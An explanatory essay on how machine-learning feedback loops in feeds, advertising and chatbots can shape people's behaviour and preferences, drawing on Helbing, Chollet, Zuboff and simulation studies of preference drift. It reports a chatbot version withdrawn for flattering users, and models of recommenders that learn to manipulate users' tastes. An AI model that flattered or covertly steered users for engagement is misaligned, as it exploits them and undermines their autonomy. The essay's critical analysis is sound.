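# Programming people: how machine learning can be used to shape human behaviour

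## What "programming people" means

The phrase "programming people" comes from a manifesto about data and democracy that Dirk Helbing, a social scientist at ETH Zurich, and eight co-authors published in the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* in 2015. Helbing, Frey and colleagues wrote in the English version, published in *Scientific American* on 25 February 2017, that "the trend goes from programming computers to programming people." They feared that software that learns from people's reactions could also learn to produce the reactions its owners want.

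Search engines and shopping sites use a person's earlier searches, purchases and movements to suggest products. *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*, published in Scientific American, says these suggestions often fit so well that the resulting decisions "feel as if they were our own", although it argues that they are really someone else's. It predicts that platforms will go further, into "persuasive computing" that would take users through whole courses of action, such as a complicated work process or the writing of free content from which a company earns money. The German sentence, which Helbing, Frey and colleagues reprinted in 2017 in *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, contains the word *also*, meaning "therefore", so it presents a conclusion from a forecast rather than an effect that anyone had measured.

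A suggestion may fit because the system predicted what the person already wanted, just as a bookseller who knows a customer's taste can pick the right novel without changing the customer. It may also fit because earlier suggestions made the person want it. The two cases feel the same to the person.

### How a feed learns from its viewers

Engineers building a video app that shows one clip after another might choose minutes watched as its objective, the measured quantity that the system should increase. They would then write a model, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, rather than rules such as "show cookery to students at night". The model uses what the app has recorded about a viewer and a clip to predict how long that viewer will watch.

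Suppose that the weight for people who watched a cookery clip yesterday stands at 4, and that for one such viewer the model therefore predicts 4 minutes of the next cookery clip. The viewer watches for 9. The training program compares the two figures and moves the weight part of the way towards the result:

new weight = old weight + step size × (minutes watched − minutes predicted)

With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises from 4 to 4.5. Real systems adjust far more weights over far more viewings, usually with more elaborate formulas, but they make the same kind of correction. The feed then puts the clips with the highest predictions first, records what happens and adjusts the weights again. This cycle is a feedback loop, and engineers call a system closed-loop if it adapts to each person's responses as they come. A television schedule is open-loop because the broadcaster sets it in advance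 and doesn't change it in response to any one viewer.

A feed that showed only the clips it already rated highly would never collect data on the others, so engineers usually make it also try clips it is uncertain about. Each trial is a small experiment on a viewer. Engineers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. If the reward is total watch time over a month, a clip that cuts tonight's viewing by a minute but brings the viewer back tomorrow scores well. So does a clip that makes the viewer keener on whatever the app has plenty of, because the objective doesn't distinguish between satisfying a taste and changing one.

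This is an unusual kind of programming because the engineers specify a measure, but nobody has to choose the viewer behaviour, such as staying up late, that raises it.

### Strong and weak programming

In a strong sense, programming people would mean choosing a behaviour in advance and reliably getting a given person to do it, much as a programmer gets a computer to return 4 for 2 + 2. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, describes a more extreme case that philosophers imagine when writing about free will. It uses the term "global manipulation" for the radical reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states, for instance by brain engineering or brainwashing, and distinguishes this from everyday tactics such as flattery and guilt trips. In a weak sense, programming people means only that a system makes some behaviour a little more likely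 across many people.

Suppose the video app starts playing the next clip automatically, and the share of viewers who watch one more clip before bed rises from 40 to 42 per cent. With ten million viewers, that is 200,000 more people staying up for another clip. The company will care about this increase, and a public health official might too. But if the change doesn't deter anyone from watching, the other 98 per cent of viewers do exactly what they would have done anyway.

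An experimenter could establish this weak effect by randomly assigning viewers to the old or the new version. Each group would need roughly 9,500 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small. But no such experiment, however large, would establish the strong claim. For that, the experimenter has to choose the target behaviour beforehand, try repeatedly to influence the same people, and count how often they comply when they would otherwise have done something else. Counting compliance alone isn't enough, because a football fan may watch football nearly every time a feed recommends it but would have watched it anyway.

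A small average effect also does not rule out a strong effect on a few people. The experiment would find the same two-point rise if every viewer became slightly more likely to stay up, or if autoplay kept up one viewer in fifty who would otherwise have gone to bed and had no effect on the rest.

Helbing and his co-authors, writing in Scientific American, treated weak programming as the present state and strong programming as where things were heading. They wrote that people are already "remotely controlled ever more successfully", but described digital slavery as what would follow if the control worked perfectly. They conceded that manipulative technologies are "only partly effective", and their German text has *bisher* ("so far") at that point.

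### Persuasion, nudges and manipulation

People use "persuasion" loosely for any way of changing someone's mind, even at gunpoint. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, prefer a narrow sense, in which persuading someone means openly offering reasons or incentives that the person can weigh. In their example, the manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late in summer. She would be persuading them if she argued that customers shop later on long days and that the staff would earn more commission, or if she offered overtime pay. Threatening to sack anyone who goes home would be coercion, because it would leave them only one acceptable option.

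The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined "nudge" for any feature of a choice's setting that predictably changes what people do "without forbidding any options" or greatly changing their economic incentives. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level nudges customers towards fruit. Defenders of nudging point out that something has to be at eye level. A good reply, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that passengers on a packed train cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job off the train just as the doors close.

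Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree on a definition. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence, in which the manipulator intentionally affects someone's decision in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, challenges this definition with a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice plans a trip to New York. Her father repeatedly tells her that she will make her parents "sick with fear", and she feels guilty and cancels. Most people would call that manipulation, even though her father hid nothing. Susser and colleagues deny that open guilt trips are manipulative. On their view, either Janice could not resist, in which case her father coerced her, or she could, in which case she acted on a bad reason.

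Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it no longer counts as manipulation once the victim notices it. The definition then depends partly on how alert the victim is, which encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the perpetrators. This is a fair objection to the definition alone, but Susser and colleagues partly answer it by separately defining manipulative *practices* as strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. A practice can meet this definition even if one target notices it and avoids being manipulated.

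Other accounts define manipulation as exploiting people's weaknesses. In an early analysis from 1978, Joel Rudinow defined it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets are a problem for this view because they work through fear and disgust and may give smokers no new information, yet they do not seem manipulative. Defenders of the view have to explain why fear of cancer is a sound basis for a decision while fear of missing out is a weakness, and they first need a theory of good decisions to do so.

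Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something, and who is indifferent to whether the chosen method shows that person any reasons they may have for doing so. A parent who turns putting on a coat into a game is a hard case, because the parent may care a great deal about the child's reasons for being warm but makes no attempt to reveal them. Klenk counts this as manipulation and adds that it is often permissible. He also accepts that a great deal of ordinary selling qualifies. The definition is consistent, but it makes "manipulation" a much weaker criticism.

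Whether the imaginary video feed is manipulative depends on which of the three accounts is used. If the company says openly that it ranks clips by expected watch time, it is hard to argue that the influence is hidden. On the weakness account, the answer depends on why viewers keep watching, since an absorbing lecture and a string of cliffhangers can produce the same watch time. Klenk's account fits the feed most closely, because the objective has no term for anyone's reasons. To test such cases, he asks whether the designers would have chosen a given notification even if it had not shown users any reason to act on it. If they chose it simply to keep people using the app, he counts it as manipulative.

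Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses, doesn't think a definition is possible. He argues that there are only clearer and less clear cases, linked by the metaphor of operating a person as a mechanism. "Programming people" is more or less a modern version of that metaphor.

### Three senses of "below awareness"

An unseen stimulus is an input that people do not consciously perceive, such as a soft drink flashed on a cinema screen for a split second. Helbing's group, writing in Scientific American, mentioned that advertising law forbids this trick. The power of such advertising is "almost certainly wildly exaggerated" in the popular imagination, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

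People can see an influence without knowing its aim. Susser and colleagues describe someone who loves martinis, worries about gaining weight and plans an evening of drinking. Knowing this, friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them. The drinker reads them and decides to stay sober, without suspecting why they were there.

A third case might be called unrecognised influence. A surgeon tells a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients agree more readily when they hear this than when they hear that 10 per cent die, although the facts are identical. The patient hears every word and may know that the surgeon favours operating, but does not realise that the wording tipped the decision.

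Fixing one of these can leave the others in place. If the surgeon announces a preference for operating, the patient knows the aim, but the surgeon's wording can still influence the decision. On the video app, no clip is shown too briefly to notice, and the company may have published its objective, but a viewer can still believe that she picked the fifth clip purely on its merits.

Sunstein has used this sort of difficulty to argue that hiddenness is too imprecise to define manipulation. One example is whether a government that prints picture warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues say no, because smokers can work out roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to drive smokers to drink. On their view, whether an influence is hidden depends mostly on whether people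 can tell its aim, and they need only a rough grasp of how it works.

People can also be partly aware of an influence. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, interviewed 12 people who had talked to a chatbot with a concealed agenda, through an interface that labelled its tactics. One of them had sensed that it was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Even full awareness does not necessarily protect people. Klenk imagines a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's ranking favours posts that stir up emotion, knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, and still becomes more resentful of the Left. This thought experiment is not evidence about real users, but the case it describes is coherent.

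### From cybernetics to the "hypernudge"

The idea of steering by feedback is much older than machine learning. In the 1940s the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. Helbing and colleagues trace their story back to Wiener, and note that some researchers soon imagined running economies and societies in the same way but lacked the technology. The video feed has a similar loop, but an objective such as minutes watched has no natural stopping point, unlike a target temperature.

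The psychologist B. F. Skinner supplied the idea of reward. He put rats and pigeons in boxes where an action such as pressing a lever brought food, and the animals learned to repeat the actions that were rewarded. In a sidebar he wrote for the *Scientific American* article, Helbing compared personalised information to Skinner's apparatus. An essay on Deutsche Telekom's website repeated both the comparison and the sentence about programming people, and added that AI systems learn which stimuli trigger which responses. Helbing also called behaviourism, Skinner's school, "long out of date". This can be consistent with fearing its method, because psychologists gave up behaviourism as a general theory of the mind but kept conditioning as a real effect. The analogy is weaker when it comes to confinement, because Skinner's animals were hungry and could not leave the box, while people can put down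 their phones.

In the late 1990s, B. J. Fogg, a researcher at Stanford University, began studying what he called persuasive technology, interactive computer systems designed to change attitudes or behaviour. His 2003 book of that name excluded coercion and deception from its definition of persuasion. Helbing and his co-authors later applied nearly the same term, "persuasive computing", to "manipulation technologies", which Fogg had tried to exclude from his definition.

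In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" for nudging driven by data. A hypernudge is like a cafeteria rearranging its shelf for each customer, and again as new data come in, instead of showing everyone the same shelf. Susser and colleagues, who adopted the term, argue that such nudges exploit individual vulnerabilities and are therefore much harder to resist, but they did not measure how much harder.

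## The argument that machine learning now optimises people's behaviour

On 28 March 2018 François Chollet, then an AI engineer at Google, published an essay on the blogging site Medium called "What worries me about AI". He was worried about social networks rather than a runaway superintelligence, an idea he had attacked in an essay four months earlier. Chollet argued that because social networks can both observe people and choose what they read, a company in Facebook's position could run a feedback loop on its users' opinions and behaviour.

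Helbing and his co-authors had made much the same argument in 2015, though less tightly. In the combined argument, online services record what people do and control much of what they see. Engineers give the software a human behaviour, such as clicking, as its objective. As data accumulate, the software gets better at increasing that behaviour, while the weaknesses in human judgement stay the same. Therefore, given enough time, whoever sets the objective can drive people's behaviour to a target.

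Hardly anyone disputes that the recording happens. The later steps are shakier.

### Watching people and choosing what they see

In *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015), Helbing described how cookies, small files that websites leave in a browser, log every click, mostly without consent, and how companies trade the results. Devices that few people would think of as media also collect data on their users. In Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, gave the example of breathing machines that people had bought for sleep apnoea. The machines secretly sent usage data to health insurers, who could use it to justify paying less.

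A log may show that a clip played for nine minutes, but not whether the viewer was enthralled or asleep. Helbing's group went too far in inferring from such records that algorithms know what people think and feel, "possibly even better than our friends and family". An optimisation loop can work without that knowledge, because it only needs a measurement that changes when the input changes.

Control over what people see is partial. A social network orders the posts in a feed, but it doesn't control what users hear from their families, and users can leave. A commentary on Chollet's essay, Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (2018), compares social networks with supermarkets, where designers use theatrical lighting, a counterclockwise floor plan and a disorienting layout to make shoppers spend more. Nobody panics about supermarkets, because anyone can go to a farmers'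 market instead. Yvonne Hofstetter, an AI entrepreneur who wrote a sidebar for the Scientific American article, agreed that control fails once a person stops responding, but she feared that people might soon have no choice. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Zuboff answers that people now depend on the internet just to deal with a tax office or a doctor. This dependence better explains why they cannot leave the internet than why they cannot leave a video feed, unless their friends or customers are only there.

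### Tasks and behaviours

Chollet's loop also needs an objective that is a human behaviour. One way to check a system for this is to ask whether its score could rise because people had changed, even if it served them no better.

A spam filter's score depends on how well it separates the messages a person wants from the ones she doesn't. The score would rise if she came to agree with the filter's mistakes, but software that can only move messages between two folders can hardly change her mind. A route planner is even safer, because engineers compare its predicted journey time with the actual one, which the driver's opinions don't affect.

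Thaler, the co-inventor of the nudge, offered route planners as a prime example of good nudging. Helbing agreed, because the driver switches the device on, sets the destination and chooses among the routes. Much the same software would not be good nudging by that standard if its makers scored it on visits to shops. *Surveil and Predict*, in La Vie des idées, recounts that the phone game Pokémon Go encouraged players to go to specific places, and that some businesses paid to be among those places.

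A search engine's objective falls between a task and a behaviour. No instrument measures whether a page is relevant, so engineers use clicks as evidence, but people tend to click on whatever is at the top. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) recounts how researchers measured this "position bias" by tracking people's eyes, and how engineers then corrected their rankings for it. The correction moved the objective back from a behaviour towards a task. Hofstetter took a harsher view, arguing that Google puts the links worth most to the company at the top and thereby controls the user's next click.

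A video feed that maximises minutes watched has a behaviour as its objective, because no number of minutes is correct independently of what viewers do. The same is true of an advertising system that earns money for each click or purchase, where everyone involved knows that the product is a change in behaviour.

Developers can train a chatbot to write code that passes a set of tests, in which case the tests determine whether it succeeded. They can also train it on users' ratings, and it can then earn a good rating for its response to a bad business plan by pointing out the flaw or by praising the plan. If praise earns higher ratings on average, training will produce more praise. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that had become flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

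The argument applies well to feeds and advertising, partly to search and chatbots, and hardly at all to filters and route planners, so it is not an argument about machine learning in general.

### Predicting clicks, hoping for preferences

Kleinberg and his co-authors, who are economists and computer scientists, distinguish people's behaviour from their preferences, by which they mean roughly what people would choose on reflection. They think a company confuses the two if it replies that raising clicks is fine because people click on what they like. The algorithm predicts behaviour, though its makers hope it predicts preferences.

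The argument's main example is an imaginary smart pantry, which observes what its owner eats and orders food accordingly. The maker earns nothing from the food and only wants a customer happy enough to buy another pantry. The owner loves Doritos and can't stop once a bag is in front of her, so she has always kept just a few small bags at home. The pantry replaces them with large bags, and then orders more. It predicts her eating very well, and she eats far more Doritos than she wants to.

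Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem. A submarine's sonar records how long a sound takes to come back, and the crew need physics to turn that time into a distance, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Interpreting clicks likewise requires a theory of why people click, which collecting more clicks doesn't supply.

Their best real evidence is an audit of Facebook that two of them carried out with other researchers. For white American users, the News Feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends, and the reverse held for Black users. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for how interested each user was in the content, and users said in a survey that they valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting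 new friends did not show the same pattern. The researchers' explanation is that people add friends deliberately but scroll without much thought, so the feed learned a bias its users would not endorse. The survey alone would prove little, because people may give flattering answers about race. The contrast between the two tools makes the explanation more convincing, as does a laboratory experiment in which time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

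This supports Chollet on one point: software that optimises for a behaviour can work against people's considered wishes even when nobody means any harm. But the pantry exploited a weakness without changing its owner's preference for eating only a few Doritos. Kleinberg and his co-authors also acknowledge that a company whose real goal is engagement has no inversion problem, because it measures engagement directly.

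Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, went further in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that an algorithm can maximise clicks better by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by showing people what they already like. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) calls this change in preferences an observer effect, because the software often disturbs the preferences it is measuring. Predictability alone does not produce clicks, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Russell therefore has to assume that predictable users also click more once the software has learned their preferences. He must also assume that the software takes account of more than the next click,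 a condition that mathematical models make precise. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, called his claim bold and surprising and asked what supported it. The question is fair, because Russell derived the claim from the algorithm's objective and did not observe it in users.

### Prediction, control and more data

Tristan Harris, a design ethicist who had worked at Google, warned in Stanford eCorner's *The End Game of AI* (2017) that technology companies' algorithms improve with every click and like, and could eventually anticipate people's thoughts and perhaps alter them. Critics object that being able to anticipate thoughts does not imply being able to alter them.

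The difference matters in practice. Suppose that an online shop can afford to send a reminder to one of two customers. Anna buys coffee every month and has a 90 per cent chance of buying without the reminder and 91 per cent with it. Ben's chances are 20 and 30 per cent. Software that only predicts purchases will choose Anna, and it will look impressive when she buys. Software that estimates the effect of the reminder will choose Ben, who gains ten points to Anna's one:

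effect of reminder = chance of buying with it − chance of buying without it

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that an online service can find out both chances. It controls what people see, so it can withhold the reminder at random from some customers like Ben and compare them with those who receive it. Hrnjic and Tomczak (2019), in *Machine learning and behavioral economics for personalized choice architecture*, describe how this might work for nudges. Their software would use a person's traits to estimate the chance that each available nudge will work, then pick the best option, including "no nudge". They recommend training it on data from randomised trials, and warn that a badly chosen nudge could be worse than none.

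Personalising such trials takes a lot of data. Detecting the two-point autoplay effect would take about 19,000 viewers, so measuring an effect of that size separately for 1,000 types of viewer would take 19 million. Large platforms have that many, and a statistical model that assumes similar types respond alike needs fewer. But a company cannot learn exactly what one viewer would have done tonight if the feed had shown her something else, however much data it has about other people. More data also brings diminishing returns, because halving the random error in an average takes four times as many observations.

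Zuboff (2019), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, argues that companies have a commercial motive to shape behaviour as well as predict it. Google at first used its search records to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash it began to use "behavioral surplus", her term for data beyond what the service needed, to match advertisements to people, and its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Advertisers pay for accurate predictions of what people will do, so companies compete to collect more data. Zuboff argues that companies eventually find that the best predictions come from intervening in behaviour, and learn to "tune, herd, and condition" people towards profitable outcomes. The motive is plausible, but the revenue figures show only that advertisers were willing to pay, not that the conditioning works. An advertisement for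 hiking boots beside a search for hiking boots may be worth a great deal without changing what anybody wants.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, makes this objection in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He thinks critics such as Zuboff believe the industry's sales talk too readily. Companies that sell advertising have a strong incentive to tell customers they can change minds, and critics who repeat this claim as a warning make it more believable. Doctorow attributes much of these companies' success to finding people who are already shopping for a product, such as a fridge, and much of their power to monopoly.

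He is right that a sales pitch is poor evidence, but the effect could still be real, and someone other than the seller should measure it. His own explanation is also consistent with part of Chollet's argument, because a monopoly gives a company more control over what people see, whether or not it makes the company better at persuasion.

### Five routes into a mind

Chollet claimed that a few simple social patterns can easily influence the human mind, and he listed five. Suppose the owner of a social network wanted a keen angler to support a new dam. The software could show her posts by other anglers who support it, so that the view seems to belong to people like her (identity reinforcement). If she posted against the dam, the software could show her post mainly to people who would attack it (negative social reinforcement). If she posted in favour, it could show her post to people or bots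 who would like it (positive social reinforcement). It could also select posts by her friends that favour the dam, so that support looks more common than it is (sampling bias). Finally, it could find out which articles had changed the minds of people with a similar profile and show her those (argument personalisation). Chollet expected that software would one day write such an article from scratch for a single reader.

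All of this can work through material that people consciously see. The angler reads every post and every reply, but she doesn't know that anyone arranged them for a purpose, and she may not realise that the hostile replies changed her mind. Helbing's 2015 paper compared personalised influence to hypnosis because people would not necessarily know what caused their actions. The comparison is misleading, since the angler has reasons for her new view and could defend it, even though somebody else selected those reasons.

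Chollet described what a network could do but gave no example of one doing it on request. He compared the five routes to security holes in software, but ones that nobody can patch because they are part of human nature.

However, people who know about a nudge can adapt to it and cancel its effect, which Hrnjic and Tomczak call "nudge creep". They also point out that a nudge can stop working once it succeeds, since an incentive to lose weight may do little for someone who has already lost it. A closed-loop system can respond by switching to another tactic. But if each tactic eventually stops working, switching may only keep the system's influence constant, and Chollet's argument depends on that influence growing. Adaptation can also make people easier to influence. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) argue in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*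 that software can sometimes reinforce the weaknesses it exploits.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, disputes the premise more directly in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them, because gullible people would have been easy to exploit, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. Propaganda mainly works on people who already agree with it. Nazi radio, for example, was effective in parts of Germany with a long history of anti-Semitism and seems to have backfired where there was little.

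This is a strong objection to the idea that a network could make anybody believe anything, but a weaker one to the idea that a feed designed to maximise watch time can steer people. Wariness protects people from false claims, but a viewer can watch another clip without believing any claim. Existing views don't prevent steering either, because most people hold several half-formed views and a feed can appeal to whichever one suits the feed's owner.

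### Which products are dangerous, and whether chatbots are

Chollet wrote that a personalised product is a threat only if it meets most of the following conditions. It detects people's states of mind, for instance through their likes and messages, and also chooses what they see. Without both, there is no feedback loop, only old-fashioned propaganda. It is central to people's lives, with typical users spending several hours a day on it. It has a social component, because approval and criticism from others influence people so effectively. The business behind it profits from manipulating users or taking up their time.

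He thought search engines fail most of these conditions. People go to them with a goal and leave once they have an answer. The company has an incentive to make the results useful, because a dissatisfied user can easily switch to a competitor. He admitted that a search engine could still bias its results.

An obvious difficulty with Chollet's argument is that he worked for Google, which had the biggest search engine. In a Twitter thread the same month, reported by Nautilus, he wrote that Facebook in effect controlled its users' political beliefs, and that "essentially nothing about the threat described applies to Google". The computer scientist Filippo Menczer told the magazine that search engines were not entirely innocent, because they also use popularity to try to predict what people will find engaging. Google also owned YouTube, which recommends videos, collects likes and comments, and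 earns money from advertising. Chollet's conditions are sensible, but he applied them too leniently to Google.

In the same essay, Chollet urged engineers to build digital assistants instead of social feeds. Today's chatbots are such assistants, and they meet his first condition more fully than any feed did in 2018, because a user may tell a chatbot outright that she is lonely or undecided. The chatbot can then write its reply for her alone, which is the argument personalisation that Chollet placed in the future. But the loop is less complete than it looks, because developers usually train a chatbot on ratings pooled from many users and give everyone the same model. It adapts to one person mainly through the current conversation and any notes it keeps from earlier ones.

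Chatbots are central to only some people's lives. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that in July 2025 about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, sending about 18 billion messages a week. That averages fewer than four messages per person per day, far short of several hours of use, but the figure is more than a year old and the average doesn't show the people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

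A chatbot user usually has no audience of friends reacting to what they say, but the chatbot itself can approve or disagree, and some users treat it as a companion. A company that charges a flat subscription has reason to keep its customers but loses money on those who talk the most. Advertising would reward it for longer conversations, as with a feed. The result of Chollet's test therefore depends on the chatbot. A companion app that earns more the longer people stay meets all four conditions for its heaviest users, while a coding assistant that an employer pays for meets perhaps one.

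### Whether anyone can optimise opinion

Chollet asked why mass manipulation had not caused upheaval if it was already possible, and answered that people were still bad at AI. Until 2015, he wrote, companies had targeted advertisements with logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula, and newer methods had only just begun to reach feeds. That explanation no longer holds, because companies have far more capable models than in 2018. If people still turn out to be hard to control, the problem must be in another part of the argument.

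Helbing and his co-authors gave a different answer in the same Scientific American article that warns of programmed citizens. They wrote that attempts to optimise opinions are "doomed to fail because of the complexity of the problem". During the swine flu epidemic of 2009, German campaigns encouraged everyone to get vaccinated, and people learned only afterwards that some recipients had developed narcolepsy. Health insurers who hand out fitness bracelets to prevent heart disease may end up paying for more hip operations. Helbing and his co-authors also say that society's complexity is growing faster than the volume of data, which is growing faster than anyone's ability to process it. They give no unit for complexity, so nobody can check this claim. But their examples make a reasonable case that a planner cannot foresee what a large intervention will do.

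A few paragraphs later, the paper claims that "whoever controls this technology can win elections". As worded, this conflicts with its claim that nobody knows how to use the "digital magic wand", because people who don't know how to use the technology can't count on winning an election with it.

The claims conflict less if they concern different targets. Optimising a society's opinions requires knowing which opinions would be best and following the consequences for years. Winning a close election requires much less. If 51 voters in every 100 favour one candidate and 49 the other, the result reverses when two of the 51 switch sides. The warning about elections therefore assumes only that people can be programmed in the weak sense, while the claim about complexity counts against programming in the strong sense and against the "digital slaves" of the article's worst case.

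Even so, "can win" is too confident. A video feed gets feedback within minutes and can adjust thousands of times a day. An election gives one result every few years, so in the meantime anyone trying to steer it has to rely on substitutes such as clicks and polls, which may move without changing any votes. Helbing's group also says that large shifts of opinion come slowly and after a delay, which makes them hard to time for polling day. And a campaign that buys targeted advertising usually faces an opponent who has bought it too. The owner of a dominant platform would not have that problem, and the article's warning fits such an owner best.

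## Mathematical models and simulations of how feedback loops change preferences

Russell predicted that click-maximising software would gain from changing its users' preferences. Mathematical models show how far ahead the software must plan for this to happen, and what other conditions must hold.

Researchers who model recommender systems usually give each simulated user a hidden state, a number or a list of numbers that stands for what the user likes at the moment. In each round the system shows some content, and the user may click on it. What the user has just seen then changes the state a little:

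chance of a click now = p(content now, state now)

next state = f(content now, state now)

The system observes the user's clicks but never the user's state. It can get more clicks by matching the user, which means finding content that suits their current state. It can also move the user by showing content that leads to a state in which people click more. If content cannot affect the state, the system can only match.

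### A feed with two kinds of content

Suppose a feed can show either calm content or outrage. The user clicks on calm content with probability 0.6, however often it appears. The probability of clicking on outrage starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.01 with each exposure, up to 0.9.

A system that considers only the next click always shows calm content and gets 60 clicks, on average, from 100 rounds. A system that always shows outrage does worse at first. It loses a tenth of a click in the first round and a little less in each round after that, until the two kinds of content draw level in round 11. By then it is 0.55 clicks behind. It makes up the loss over the next ten rounds, so the totals are equal after 21. From round 41 the user clicks on outrage nine times in ten, and the total for 100 rounds is:

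(0.50 + 0.51 + … + 0.90) + 59 × 0.90 = 28.7 + 53.1 = 81.8

So a system that plans 20 rounds ahead or fewer leaves the user's preferences unchanged, while one with the same objective that plans further ahead gives the user a taste for outrage. Engineers often express far-sightedness as a discount factor, the share of a click's value that remains if the click comes one round later. If this feed runs indefinitely, the system gains more by giving the user a taste for outrage once the factor is above about 0.91.

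A short-sighted system can still reach the same outcome by accident. Suppose it shows outrage in one round out of twenty to keep its estimates up to date. After 220 rounds, the user has seen outrage eleven times and would click on it with probability 0.61. Outrage is now the better choice even for the next click, so the system switches to it.

### How training can reveal a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that training software only on immediate results can fail to prevent the problem. They distinguish between an incentive that is present and one that a learning system acts on. In the feed above, the incentive to build up a taste for outrage is present from the start, but a system that learns only from the next click does not act on it. A change in the training procedure can cause the system to act on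 it, even if the objective stays the same.

In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move, choosing in each round to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns it half a point more in the current round but one point less in the next. A program trained to maximize only its current score should therefore always defect, and with ordinary training the programs nearly always did.

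The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side. The procedure regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the step size. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but selection favoured copies that happened to cooperate, because they were benefiting from their earlier cooperation. Another common method, Q-learning, sometimes failed the test even without this selection. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

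A company may do something similar without meaning to. It could train a feed on the next click, run several versions for a month and keep the one with the most activity. The monthly comparison can then favour a version that changes its users.

Krueger and his co-authors also simulated a simple news service. Showing an article at the top of the page always made the type of user who saw it more interested in similar articles, and the more users liked what they saw, the more often they returned. In 20 paired runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it.

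After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of user was left. This matters for measuring preference shifts, because a feed's audience can become more extreme when moderate users leave, even if nobody has changed their mind.

As a remedy, the researchers tried rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment. A program that influences its users for the sake of later rewards then loses them to another program before those rewards arrive. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service. The news experiment shows that the choice of training method can speed up the drift in simulated readers' interests. It can't show that real readers' interests drift, because the researchers built the drift into the simulation.

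### When interests run away

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied when a user's interest in something grows or shrinks without limit, which they call degeneracy. In the simplest case, each showing of an item multiplies the user's interest by a fixed factor. Starting from an interest of 1, a user with a factor of 1.1 reaches about 117 after 50 showings and becomes obsessed, while a user with a factor of 0.9 falls to about 0.005 and gets bored. The system controls how often the item is shown, but the factor depends on the user, so two users who start with the same interest and are treated the same by the feed can end up with very different interests.

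They also proved more generally that if strong interest tends to get stronger and weak interest weaker, by at least some small amount with each showing, then interest will change without limit given enough showings.

Their simulation showed a user five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. Clicking an item moved the user's interest in it by a small amount, drawn at random for each item, and ignoring the item moved that interest by the same amount in the other direction. They compared five recommenders. One picked items at random, and the user's interests drifted slowly. The other four soon narrowed their recommendations to about five items each.

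The fastest drift came from a recommender that ignored the user's current interests and picked the items whose appeal would grow most quickly. It also earned the most clicks in the long run, like the system that always shows outrage. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests caused the second-fastest drift, so better predictions did not prevent it. Adding a little random noise to this recommender's choices sped up the drift, because it sometimes picked items whose appeal had more room to grow. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

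Jiang and his co-authors recommend constant random exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that no single item appears too often. When the supply grew in proportion to time, the two recommenders that had to learn from clicks stopped causing runaway interests, but the two with perfect knowledge still caused them. A constant supply of new clips does not necessarily protect a video platform's viewers in this way, because the "items" in the model can also be whole categories. A viewer's interest in cookery can still run away even if new cookery clips appear every day.

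### Polarise first, satisfy later

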